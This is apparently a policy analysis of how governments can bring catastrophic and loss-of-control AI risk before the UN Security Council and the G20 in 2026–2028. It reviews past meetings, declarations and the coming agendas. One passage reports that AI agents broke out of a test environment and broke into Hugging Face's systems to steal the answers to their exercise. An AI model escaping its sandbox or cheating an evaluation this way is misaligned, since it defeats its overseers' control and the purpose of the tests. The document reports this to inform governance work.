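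Article 99 suits an emergency better than a general warning. If an AI system disabled part of a country's power grid and that country blamed a rival government, the Secretary-General could call for a meeting within hours and ask both sides for the facts. If the Secretary-General instead wrote to the Council that future models may become uncontrollable, members could object that no particular matter yet threatens peace. Advocates could prepare for an emergency by agreeing with the Secretary-General's office on what kind of incident would justify a letter and which scientists could advise at short notice.

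### Writing the concept note

The host normally circulates a concept note, a short paper that explains why the Council is meeting and lists questions for speakers. South Korea sent its note on 18 September 2025 for a meeting on 24 September. A foreign ministry can write a speech in six days but can't change a policy, so a host that wants new commitments should share its questions with the main capitals well before it formally sends the note.

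The questions strongly influence the speeches. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, the South Korean note invited states to discuss how to maximise AI's benefits, how they develop and use it, including in the military, and what role the Council might play. A minister could answer all of these questions without mentioning catastrophe. The question about the Council's role also made it easy for governments that distrust the UN to object, and the American speaker rejected centralised control.

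A sponsor interested in loss of control would do better to ask narrow, practical questions, such as how a government would warn others if an AI system developed on its territory broke into computers abroad, and who in that government has the authority to order a company to shut a system down. Any of the three powers could answer these questions without accepting a new UN body, and a refusal to answer would also be informative.

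### Choosing a format

An Arria-formula meeting is the easiest kind to arrange. It is named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in 1992. One or more members invite the rest to an informal discussion. Nobody votes on the agenda, and a government that dislikes the subject can stay away or send a junior official. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held such a meeting in December 2023 on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Greece, France and South Korea hosted another in April 2025 on using safe and trustworthy AI to maintain peace. South Korea and France later held formal meetings on AI during their presidencies. A smaller state could also start with an informal meeting, to find out which members are interested, before arranging a formal one.

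The Council can also hold an informal interactive dialogue, a private conversation between its members and invited guests. It used this format on 2 September 2026 to discuss practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. Officials may speak more frankly in private, but outsiders will have trouble learning what they said.

In a formal briefing, invited experts speak first and the Council's members respond. In an open debate, states outside the Council can also speak, which makes the discussion more representative but slower and less focused. South Korea had to resume its debate twice, as the title of the United Nations' *(Resumption 2) Open debate of the Security Council* indicates, and Australia's foreign minister spoke two days after the opening, when the heads of government had already left.

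A briefing is usually the better choice for catastrophic risk, because the fifteen Council members can respond to the same evidence in one afternoon. An open debate makes more sense when the sponsor's main difficulty is the accusation that a few countries are deciding for everyone.

### Choosing briefers

The Council may invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. Members usually accept the president's list of speakers, though they can object and demand a procedural vote. Secretary-General Guterres has often briefed the Council on AI, and hosts have also invited scientists and company executives.

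A Chinese or Russian diplomat can more easily dismiss a warning about AI as a Western concern if every expert in the room comes from the West. Britain's 2023 meeting included both Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi. Since then, the outside experts at the main AI meetings have all worked at Western institutions or companies. A host could invite one of the two Chinese members or the Russian member of the UN's scientific panel to speak alongside its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio.

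Company executives bring publicity and first-hand knowledge of frontier AI, but they also have products to sell. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. Pairing an executive with a scientist who has no stake in the company lets governments hear first-hand detail and an independent assessment of it.

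### Deciding what text to seek

A sponsor can ask only for a meeting, and this is often wise. The host may then publish its own summary, which no other member has to endorse. If the sponsor wants agreement, it has three main options.

A press statement gives the members' shared view to journalists. It is the least formal agreed text and can follow an event within a day, but it is not a formal decision of the Council. A presidential statement is more useful as a precedent. Any member can block either kind, so Bahrain or Latvia has as much power here as the United States. Drafters often circulate a text with a deadline and treat silence as consent.

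A resolution carries more weight than a presidential statement but can sometimes be easier to get. A reluctant permanent member can abstain on a resolution and state its objections in its speech, but it cannot abstain on a presidential statement. If a permanent member is unhappy but unwilling to use its veto, the sponsor should consider a short, non-binding resolution.

The Council has already agreed on general wording about technology. In 2021 it recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for UN peacekeeping. In October 2024, under Switzerland's presidency, all fifteen members accepted a presidential statement on how scientific developments may affect peace and security. Both texts help to answer a diplomat who says that technology is outside the Council's remit, though neither says that AI could cause mass death.

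According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism on 11 September 2026, their first on the subject in five years, after reportedly tense talks over naming specific groups and new language on technology. All three powers want to stop terrorists. If they argued over technology even in a statement on terrorism, a statement on loss of control over AI will need months of preparation.

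### What the meetings discussed and produced

#### July 2023

James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI. Guterres told members that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of catastrophic and existential risks. He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, inspired by organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Clark said that governments could not leave the development of powerful AI to private companies alone, and needed to be able to test such systems themselves.

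Speakers thus discussed catastrophic risk seriously, though they also covered disinformation, autonomous weapons and peacekeeping. Mozambique, then an elected member, made the most pertinent proposal by a state outside the three powers. It said that governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. A similar approach could be useful with cautious governments, which can say what evidence would change their minds without conceding that it exists yet. The meeting ended without an agreed text.

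#### December 2024

Antony Blinken presided over a discussion of both opportunities and risks, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. Guterres briefed the Council again, along with Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, two of the best-known AI researchers. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had long doubted that AI would escape human control. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, built the image collection that helped start the modern boom in AI.

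Neither scientist was known for warning about loss of control, so the members did not hear from a leading advocate of that concern. The choice of briefers therefore reflects the American host's priorities more than the state of scientific opinion. This meeting also produced no agreed text.

#### September 2025

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the largest of the meetings. He compared AI to a tiger cub that may grow up to be dangerous, an analogy he took from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

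The briefings covered very different concerns. Guterres set out four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent rules, reliable information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. He called for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control and said only humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. He did not discuss the possibility of a civilian AI model escaping its developer's control.

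Speaking to the Security Council by video, Bengio said that AI might surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that nobody yet knew how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions. He warned that, at the extreme, AI could operate irreversibly outside anyone's control, and he thought governments should prepare for this even if the probability was small. He also said that agreements would need technical means of verification, in both software and hardware, because countries may not trust each other.

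The third briefer, Yejin Choi of Stanford, spoke mainly about access. She wanted smaller models that need less data and computing power, better performance in languages other than English, and public research that does not depend on a handful of companies. Many developing countries find these goals more urgent than the risk of losing control of AI. But cheaper and more widely available models could also make misuse harder to prevent, and the meeting did little to resolve the conflict between widening access and preventing misuse.

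The states' speeches were similarly varied. Members raised military misuse, digital inequality and the need for global rules, and disagreed over whether governance should be central or national, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, predicted a flood of "super-powerful AI" and offered "resilience" as the answer, the United Nations reported. France's delegate pointed to the Global Partnership on AI, which France had launched with Canada.

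Penny Wong, Australia's foreign minister, came closest among these speakers to describing a catastrophe. In her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025), she warned that AI's potential use in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems "challenges the future of humanity". She argued that human judgement and conscience had so far held back nuclear war, but that AI has no such concern and cannot be held accountable. She wanted the Council to promote responsible behaviour by states and support confidence-building steps that make governments less suspicious of each other. Her concern was AI in command of weapons, which is narrower than loss of control over AI in general.

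About one in three briefings therefore dealt directly with catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Most of the others were about weapons or development, and members adopted no text.

#### The meetings of 2026

France organised the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it on 23 September 2026. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), he said the summer's break-ins had persuaded France that the risk was serious enough to bring to the Council.

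One of them involved Hugging Face, a French-American platform for sharing AI models. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July had entered it to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, Stanciuc reports. At Barrot's invitation, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the Council with Bengio and with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the two companies whose models had carried out the attacks.

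The proposals were more specific than in earlier years. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman also wanted fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly found weaknesses. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for states to evaluate frontier AI.

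Amodei's example is promising because Trump had already offered to lead an effort against biological weapons. Starting with incident reporting may be easier, since the United States and China had just reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. A Council text could encourage other states to make similar deals.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for transparency from AI companies and better protection against accidents, Xinhua's Chinese service reported. Barrot urged governments to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. But the American speaker said rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to choose its own controls. Neither Xinhua nor the Center on International Cooperation reported an agreed text.

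Barrot called the meeting the first step in an irreversible effort at regulation. He had organised it, which is a reason to give his judgement somewhat less weight. France did get loss of control discussed in the chamber, with evidence from real incidents and replies from all three powers.

The Council has since done some follow-up. Its informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, and the Council discussed AI, drones and the changing nature of war on 24 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Guterres condemned "killer robots" at the Council meeting. The group could give members regular access to specialists, but the discussion had already moved back towards weapons, so members who care about frontier AI will have to keep asking the Council to discuss it.

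| Meeting | Chair | Outside briefers | Place of catastrophic risk | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, UK | James Cleverly | Jack Clark, Zeng Yi | Prominent in some briefings | None |
| December 2024, US | Antony Blinken | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | Minor | None |
| September 2025, South Korea | Lee Jae Myung | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | Central to one briefing | None |
| September 2026, France | Jean-Noël Barrot | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue | The main subject | None reported |

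### Does AI belong in the Council?

The case for the Council starts from Article 39 of the UN Charter, which empowers it to determine the existence of "any threat to the peace", after which it can impose binding measures. The article does not require the threat to come from an army or a government. In 2026 France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's mandate.

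Critics can object that most AI is civilian and that a future danger is not yet a threat to the peace. This is a good argument against putting AI as a whole before the Council, but a much weaker one against a meeting on engineered pandemics, nuclear command or systems that break into foreign networks. *Aware but Unwired* notes that the Council has barely worked out how Article 39 applies to AI. Members could begin with example incidents and ask which kinds would justify a meeting and which would justify sanctions.

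A more practical difficulty, according to the same report, is that the Council was designed for cases where it is clear who did what. An AI incident may involve a private company, a system that nobody fully understands and a victim in a third country. Even the company may not know at first what happened. Members also lack a regular source of technical advice, so they could mistake an accident for an attack. But they would face that problem in a crisis whether or not they had discussed AI beforehand, which is a reason to prepare.

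The Council's membership is harder to defend. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out that its permanent seats still reflect the politics of 1945 and that diplomacy moves more slowly than the technology. Africa, Latin America and India have no permanent seat, and governments there can fairly object if fifteen states write rules for a technology that affects everyone. Open debates let them speak but not vote. Supporters of the Council can answer that it includes the two countries where nearly all frontier AI is developed, though this is a better argument for discussing AI there than for legislating on it.

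The veto is an even greater weakness. The United States and China, the states that most need rules, can each block any binding measure against their own companies, so a sponsor cannot get enforceable limits on frontier AI from the Council if either objects. The Council could impose duties on everyone else only if those two agreed, which would look like a cartel to countries trying to catch up. The best reply is that the veto applies only to decisions, so members can still exchange information, question briefers and agree on voluntary measures.

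The record so far gives little support to another fear some states have, that the Council will crowd out the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in the same month as the American Council meeting. It created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, after two formal Council meetings on AI. In September 2026 leaders and ministers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements to the Assembly, up from five in 2022. Klare (2025) treated the Council and Assembly meetings of September 2025 as parts of one effort in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

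Under the Charter, the Assembly may not make recommendations on a particular dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. That rule would hardly affect general work on AI standards, but it might matter if the Council took up a specific incident. A sponsor could reassure other states by saying in the concept note that the Assembly's processes will continue.

*Aware but Unwired* concludes that the most realistic course is to adapt what the Council already has, with recurring briefings on AI and more attention to AI in its work on individual countries. This is sensible because most of it needs no new institution, but it would suit military AI better than loss of control. The Council's work on Sudan or Syria will not cover a dangerous model being developed in California or Hangzhou. A sponsor concerned with frontier AI should therefore press for an annual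 briefing, perhaps from the scientific panel, with a standing invitation to report serious incidents.

### The calendar for 2027

The Council presidency rotates in the English alphabetical order of the members' names. Based on France's turn in September 2026, the presidents in 2027 should be Portugal in January, Russia in February, Trinidad and Tobago in March, Britain in April, the United States in May, Zimbabwe in June, Austria in July, Bahrain in August, China in September, Colombia in October, the Democratic Republic of the Congo in November and France in December. Latvia and Liberia preside in late 2026 and will not do so again before they leave the Council.

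Britain looks like the most promising host in the first half of the year. It held the Council's first AI meeting, its foreign secretary spoke about AI accidents in September 2026, and it will chair the G20 in 2027. A sponsor that wants the April slot should already be talking to the British government. Austria has led diplomatic efforts on autonomous weapons and could widen the subject in July, though it might prefer to focus on weapons. In December, France can return to its own initiative and ask what governments and companies have done since 2026.

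China holds the Council presidency in September, when world leaders gather in New York. It has asked the Council to study AI's effect on conflicts, and a meeting it leads could attract developing countries that distrust Western hosts. The meeting would probably focus largely on access to AI and complaints about technological barriers. A sponsor could propose that China include loss of control, a concern its ambassador raised in 2023, and invite both Chinese and American scientists. Washington might then object more to China hosting the meeting than to its subject.

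A new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027, after Guterres's second term ends. Any permanent member can veto the Council's recommendation of a candidate, so the successor will start with at least the tolerance of all three powers. That may make the new Secretary-General cautious about confronting them, but it also gives him or her a chance to raise AI privately before positions harden. Supporters should ask early for a regular briefing on AI incidents and a clear view on when Article 99 would apply.

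Wong used her 2025 statement to promote Australia's bid for an elected seat in 2029-30. The General Assembly elected the members for 2027-28 in June 2026, so the vote on Australia's bid will probably be in mid-2028. Australia needs the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, so it will spend much of 2027 making promises to other governments. It could publicly promise to hold a Council meeting on catastrophic AI risk, and it could start sooner by co-hosting an Arria-formula meeting with a current member.

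## Bringing the question to the G20

Australia is a permanent member of the G20, so it will not need to win an election to raise catastrophic AI risk there. Any member can propose wording in any year. But the G20 has no procedural vote, so nine willing governments cannot force a discussion as they can in the Security Council. The G20 presidency also shapes the agenda for a year, instead of a month as in the Council.

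### From a priority to a declaration

Each G20 presidency starts by announcing its priorities. For 2026 the United States chose limiting regulation, securing affordable energy supplies and pioneering new technologies, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025). The working groups, where officials prepare the detail, cover those themes and trade, according to The East is Read's *CCG shares Global Solutions Summit Report on the 2026 T20 U.S. Process* (2026). A government that wants to discuss loss of control over AI therefore has to raise it under a heading meant to promote technology.

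The G20's work runs on two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors handle growth, debt and banking. Sherpas, the officials who negotiate for each leader before the summit, oversee nearly everything else, including most work on AI. Working groups draft texts, ministers agree on them, and the sherpas draw on the ministers' wording to write the leaders' declaration. The sherpas often argue over the last few sentences until the night before the summit.

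The sherpas for the 2026 summit first met in December 2025, a year before it. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that they were drafting the declaration by their second session, at the end of June. They discussed the draft again in Washington in early October, according to Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026).

A member other than the host has the best chance of getting a subject included by raising it early, in a working group. Suppose a Canadian official proposes a sentence there calling on governments to share information about serious AI incidents. If ministers accept the sentence, Canada's sherpa can quote it when sherpas negotiate the leaders' text. If Canada first proposes it in the final week, other sherpas can reply that their ministers have never considered it. Members can also ask an organisation such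 as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to write a report, which gives them a reason to return to the subject when the report arrives.

The G20 host decides which working groups meet, invites the guests and writes the first draft, so it can keep a subject out mainly by not raising it. Every sentence needs all members' agreement, so no member can add the subject alone.

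Other members have still overcome a reluctant host. Australia tried to keep climate change off the agenda when it hosted the 2014 summit in Brisbane, but the United States and European governments insisted, and the leaders' communiqué included a paragraph on climate that expressed support for the Green Climate Fund. The United States and China had announced a joint climate deal days earlier, which made it hard for Australia to argue that the subject was too divisive. A bilateral understanding on AI could help a sponsor in the same way.

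Hosts also need the other members' consent, which gives each member leverage. John Kirton, who directs the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, thinks Washington wants the Miami summit to be a success that all members back. *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton 2026) also describes a case in which this leverage was limited. China objected to four paragraphs of the finance ministers' draft in Asheville, North Carolina, on 1 September. The United States published the text anyway as a chair's statement, with a footnote recording the objections, so China avoided endorsing the paragraphs but did not get them removed.

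### What the G20 has agreed about AI

The G20's main text on AI is the G20 AI Principles, which digital ministers took from the OECD and agreed on in June 2019. Leaders welcomed them in Osaka three weeks later. China and Russia do not belong to the OECD, so the G20 brought them into a set of principles that mostly Western governments had written. One principle holds that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, and should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk" even under foreseeable misuse. Another calls for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", but neither principle mentions mass death or a system that people cannot stop.

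The OECD strengthened its own version in 2024 by adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The G20 has not updated its 2019 principles to match. A sponsor could propose the same addition there. The United States has already accepted it in the OECD, and it would require no new institution.

At the 2023 New Delhi summit, leaders reaffirmed the G20's AI principles and agreed to discuss international governance of AI further. They listed safety and "appropriate human oversight" among a dozen matters to address, alongside privacy, bias and data protection. They also promised a "pro-innovation" approach that would take risks into account. Nothing in the declaration's paragraph on AI suggested that a safety failure could be worse than a breach of privacy.

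In their 2024 Rio de Janeiro declaration, G20 leaders referred to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and recognised a role for the UN, but they were more specific about inequality and the effect of AI on workers. In Johannesburg in 2025, leaders again referred to safety in general terms and gave most of their attention to development, including an initiative on AI for Africa. The United States was absent, so a sponsor cannot cite the Johannesburg text as something Washington has accepted.

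#### The Chapel Hill texts

G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), which cited Reuters. Canada had signalled it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

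The ministers agreed on three documents. Their AI Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026) set out nine aims on skills and jobs, such as apprenticeships, AI teaching in schools and retraining for public servants. Companies and universities support them voluntarily through a separate compact. The objectives contain no commitment on catastrophic risk.

The main ministerial statement (G20, 2026) covers public services, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. Ministers endorsed "secure and trustworthy" AI but left out the word "safe", which leaders had used in Rio. The word "safety" appears once, in a passage on comparing test data to ease trade. Ministers mentioned "protecting our peoples from risks" but did not say which risks.

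Both the statement and the objectives recall the 2019 principles. This helps a sponsor because the reference preserves the Osaka language on safety. The United States accepted that language in 2019, when Donald Trump was president, and his administration acknowledged it again in 2026. But ministers in Chapel Hill only acknowledged the principles, while leaders in New Delhi had reaffirmed their commitment to them.

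In the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of recommendations for governments, ministers agreed to apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and to limit new regulation to "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". They also called on members to preserve national sovereignty in governing technology, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions".

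The American request therefore succeeded only in part. Ministers created no new AI institution, but they did not rule one out, and they left room for talks. Aviation and medical regulators can check AI in aircraft and hospitals, but a general-purpose model that escapes its developer's control may fall outside every regulator's sector. A sponsoring government could argue that this is a "novel consideration" under the Carolina Principles, which its ministers accepted.

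Some reports made the agreement sound more restrictive than it was. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that members had backed rules on demonstrated harms instead of hypothetical risks. The three documents contain no such wording. The claim resembles a remark by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who urged governments at the meeting not to regulate "theoretical and hypothetical harm". An opponent may cite Huang's view as G20 policy, so a sponsor should have the texts at hand.

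US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). He called it a "historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The countries did agree, but the texts commit them to little. TechRepublic reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, pointed to the dangers that rogue AI models had exposed, but the agreed text did not include her concern.

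The chair's statement from the finance ministers' meeting came closer to naming a danger. In it, the G20 (2026) welcomed investment in AI while "recognizing the importance of addressing risks", including those to the financial and other sectors. This sentence is in paragraph 5, and China objected only to paragraphs 4, 10, 11 and 13, so the United States, China and Russia all accepted it.

| Text | Safety | Severe harm | Loss of control | Accepted by all three powers |
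|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka principles, 2019 | A principle of its own | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2023 | One item in a list | No | No | Yes |
| Rio declaration, 2024 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | No | No | Yes |
| Johannesburg declaration, 2025 | General references | No | No | No, the US was absent |
| Asheville chair's statement, 2026 | Risks to finance and other sectors | No | No | Yes, for the AI sentence |
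| Chapel Hill texts, 2026 | "Secure and trustworthy" AI | No | No | Yes |

### The Miami summit

The United States has removed much of what earlier presidencies discussed. James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that climate change, debt, development and inequality would be dropped, though debt survived in the finance track, where ministers gave it two paragraphs at Asheville. Two delegates told Patrick in the summer that American negotiators wanted to remove language on poverty, the energy transition and gender, and preferred to discuss immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade".

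That list includes terrorism but not AI safety, so a sponsor could propose a clause on terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. This would fit the American agenda and Trump's 2025 proposal on the subject. A clause on losing control of AI would fit less easily, because nobody intends that harm.

The guest list for Miami is also shorter than the one for Johannesburg, where forty-two countries sent delegations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the G20 had become "the G100". The outgoing, current and next presidencies normally work together as a "troika" to carry subjects from one year to the next. South Africa's exclusion from Miami breaks that link and removes the most natural defender of any AI language from Johannesburg.

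The United States also invited Vladimir Putin, but Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation, as Meduza's *Kremlin says Foreign Minister Lavrov will lead Russia’s delegation to the G20* (2026) reported. Putin last attended a G20 summit in person in 2019, according to Xinhua's *Russian FM to lead Moscow's delegation at G20 Miami summit* (2026). Lavrov can approve a text that Moscow has already cleared, but he is much less likely than Putin to agree to a new proposal during the summit.

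Most governments will focus on the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. One of Patrick's two sources said the Americans saw the summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi". Both sources were anonymous and unhappy with the American draft, so they may have exaggerated. Kirton's view that Washington wants a successful declaration is compatible with theirs, because a short text on uncontroversial matters would let Trump have both a consensus and the photograph.

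With eight days left, a sponsor who has not yet raised catastrophic risk with the sherpas is almost certainly too late to get a new paragraph, but could still get a few words added to an existing sentence on AI. The easiest change to defend would be restoring "safe" before "secure and trustworthy", since all three powers have previously accepted the word. A leader could also use a speech to ask the others to return to the subject in 2027. When the declaration appears, it will be worth checking whether it mentions AI at all, and also whether it recalls the Osaka principles and mentions human control.

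### Do G20 promises matter?

The G20 Research Group has tried to measure compliance with summit commitments since the first leaders' summit in 2008. Its analysts, many of them students, choose a set of priority commitments from each declaration and check what each member did to meet them before the next summit. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group averages the scores and converts the result to a percentage.

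For example, if twelve of twenty members comply fully, six comply partly and two fail, the average is +0.5, or 75%. If all twenty comply partly, the result is 50%. Because partial compliance counts as half, the long-run average of about 70% does not mean that members have fully kept seven promises in ten.

The method also has trouble showing whether a summit caused a policy, because a government can score +1 for carrying out something it had already planned. Vague promises are also easier to keep. If members pledge to "promote trustworthy AI", a training course might count, whereas a pledge to name an office that receives reports of AI incidents is kept only if the office is named.

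The scores are a particularly weak guide to catastrophic AI risk, because the G20 has never made a commitment on it. Even AI in general is a small part of the G20's output. Of the 41 commitments Kirton counted in the Asheville statement, three concerned digital matters, and only one of those was about AI.

Two older promises are more informative than the average. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders called for banks to hold more capital against losses. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, wrote detailed standards, and national regulators made them binding on banks. In 2009 the leaders promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term, but they let each government decide which of its subsidies were inefficient. Governments still spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on fossil fuel subsidies.

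For the bank promise, expert supervisors wrote the standards, regulators had legal power over the firms, and a recent disaster made refusal embarrassing. Even so, members were still sharing their plans for the final parts of the Basel rules at Asheville, about sixteen years after work on the rules began. The AI promises so far look more like the promise on subsidies. A sponsor can improve on them by naming who will act and by when, but should expect results to take years unless a crisis speeds them up.

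### Treating AI as a threat to financial stability

Governments can discuss dangerous AI capabilities in the G20's finance track without asking the G20 to become a security forum. Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to find a flaw in software that hundreds of banks share. If the attacker exploits the flaw before the banks repair it, payments may stop in several countries at once. Customers and investors who do not know which banks are safe may then withdraw their money from all of them.

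The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators, is the body best placed to study this. In April 2026 its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, asked ministers to watch government bond markets, asset prices and private credit, according to the FSB. By August frontier AI had become a leading concern. Bailey warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that it could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks and undermine confidence across the financial system.

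As well as advising banks, Bailey asked authorities to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis". The request concerns what AI developers do before anyone attacks a bank, and it comes from an institution that finance ministers already trust. Regulators from all three powers sit on the board, so this approach also avoids the American objection to new institutions.

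A sponsor could build on the common format the board completed in 2025 for financial firms to report cyberattacks and other operational failures to regulators in different countries. Members could ask the board to add questions about whether an AI system was involved, which model it was and whether its operator could stop it. They could also ask for an exercise in which central banks and AI developers respond together to a simulated attack on several payment systems. The exercise would test whether participants know whom to contact to have a model shut down.

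This approach has serious limits. The board has no authority over AI companies, and its recommendations do not bind its members. Its main remedies also protect the financial system more than the public. The Financial Stability Board (2026) stressed response and recovery at banks and resilience at their critical suppliers. A bank's backups would not protect people from an engineered pandemic, and a model could escape its developer's control with no effect on markets until it was too late to respond.

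Ministers' enthusiasm may also be limited. The Asheville statement refers to AI mostly as a source of growth, and members said they looked forward to the board's forthcoming paper on "responsible adoption" by financial firms. The G7 finance chiefs discussed advanced AI models at their own meeting that week, according to Adnkronos' *G20 Finance Leaders Kick Off Meeting in U.S* (2026). China and Russia did not attend that meeting. If the franker discussion takes place in the G7, the G20 may hear only the conclusions.

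The finance track is still worth using for cyberattacks, because they clearly endanger markets and financial regulators have real powers in their own countries. A sponsor should use it to establish incident reporting and contacts with developers, and should raise biological misuse and loss of control with the sherpas instead.

### Britain in 2027 and South Korea in 2028

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit and wants AI to be the central subject of its year. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use the presidency to act as an honest broker of a global agreement, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026) reports that he believes governments, rather than technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI. The leaders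 will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026).

Burnham set out his central principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, before a parliamentary committee on 30 November (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI able to improve itself "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). No previous G20 host has put loss of control at the centre of its presidency.

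Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would provide for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Incident reporting has the best prospects because the United States and China already have a narrow arrangement of their own. Human intervention is close to China's "pause button", and Russia has insisted on human autonomy in its own terms. Independent checks will be much harder to agree on because all three powers would resist foreign inspectors. Britain may have to settle for each government testing the models its own companies build.

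Britain has experience that other G20 hosts lack, having held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Fifteen of the G20's nineteen member countries signed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China. Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa did not. The Biden administration signed for the United States, so the present one may not feel bound, but Britain can start from wording that most members have already accepted.

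Britain also has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Its tests could give G20 officials shared evidence, although Chinese and Russian officials may be wary of findings from a British security body.

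The plan's weakness is its dependence on Washington and Beijing. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarised reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles. The article's title refers to a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could agree on stronger rules without waiting for everyone, but it would lose the G20's main advantage if it left out one of the three powers.

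Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Britain has put an international agreement ahead of dedicated AI legislation at home. As a result, a country that blocks the compact could also delay British law. Other governments may reasonably ask why they should accept duties that the host has not yet imposed on its own companies. Britain would be more persuasive if it passed at least its incident-reporting rules before the summit.

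South Korea is due to hold the G20 presidency in 2028, as leaders agreed in Johannesburg. It co-hosted the second AI safety summit with Britain in Seoul in May 2024. At that summit, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they had set. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of the largest models.

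The Seoul promises were voluntary and let each company choose its own limits, but they give Korean officials a precedent that includes a Chinese firm. Sponsors should approach the Korean government during the British presidency, while the two governments can still plan together. If the Manchester summit produces a promise on incident reporting, sponsors could ask for a progress report in 2028, so that each member has to explain to the other leaders what it has done.

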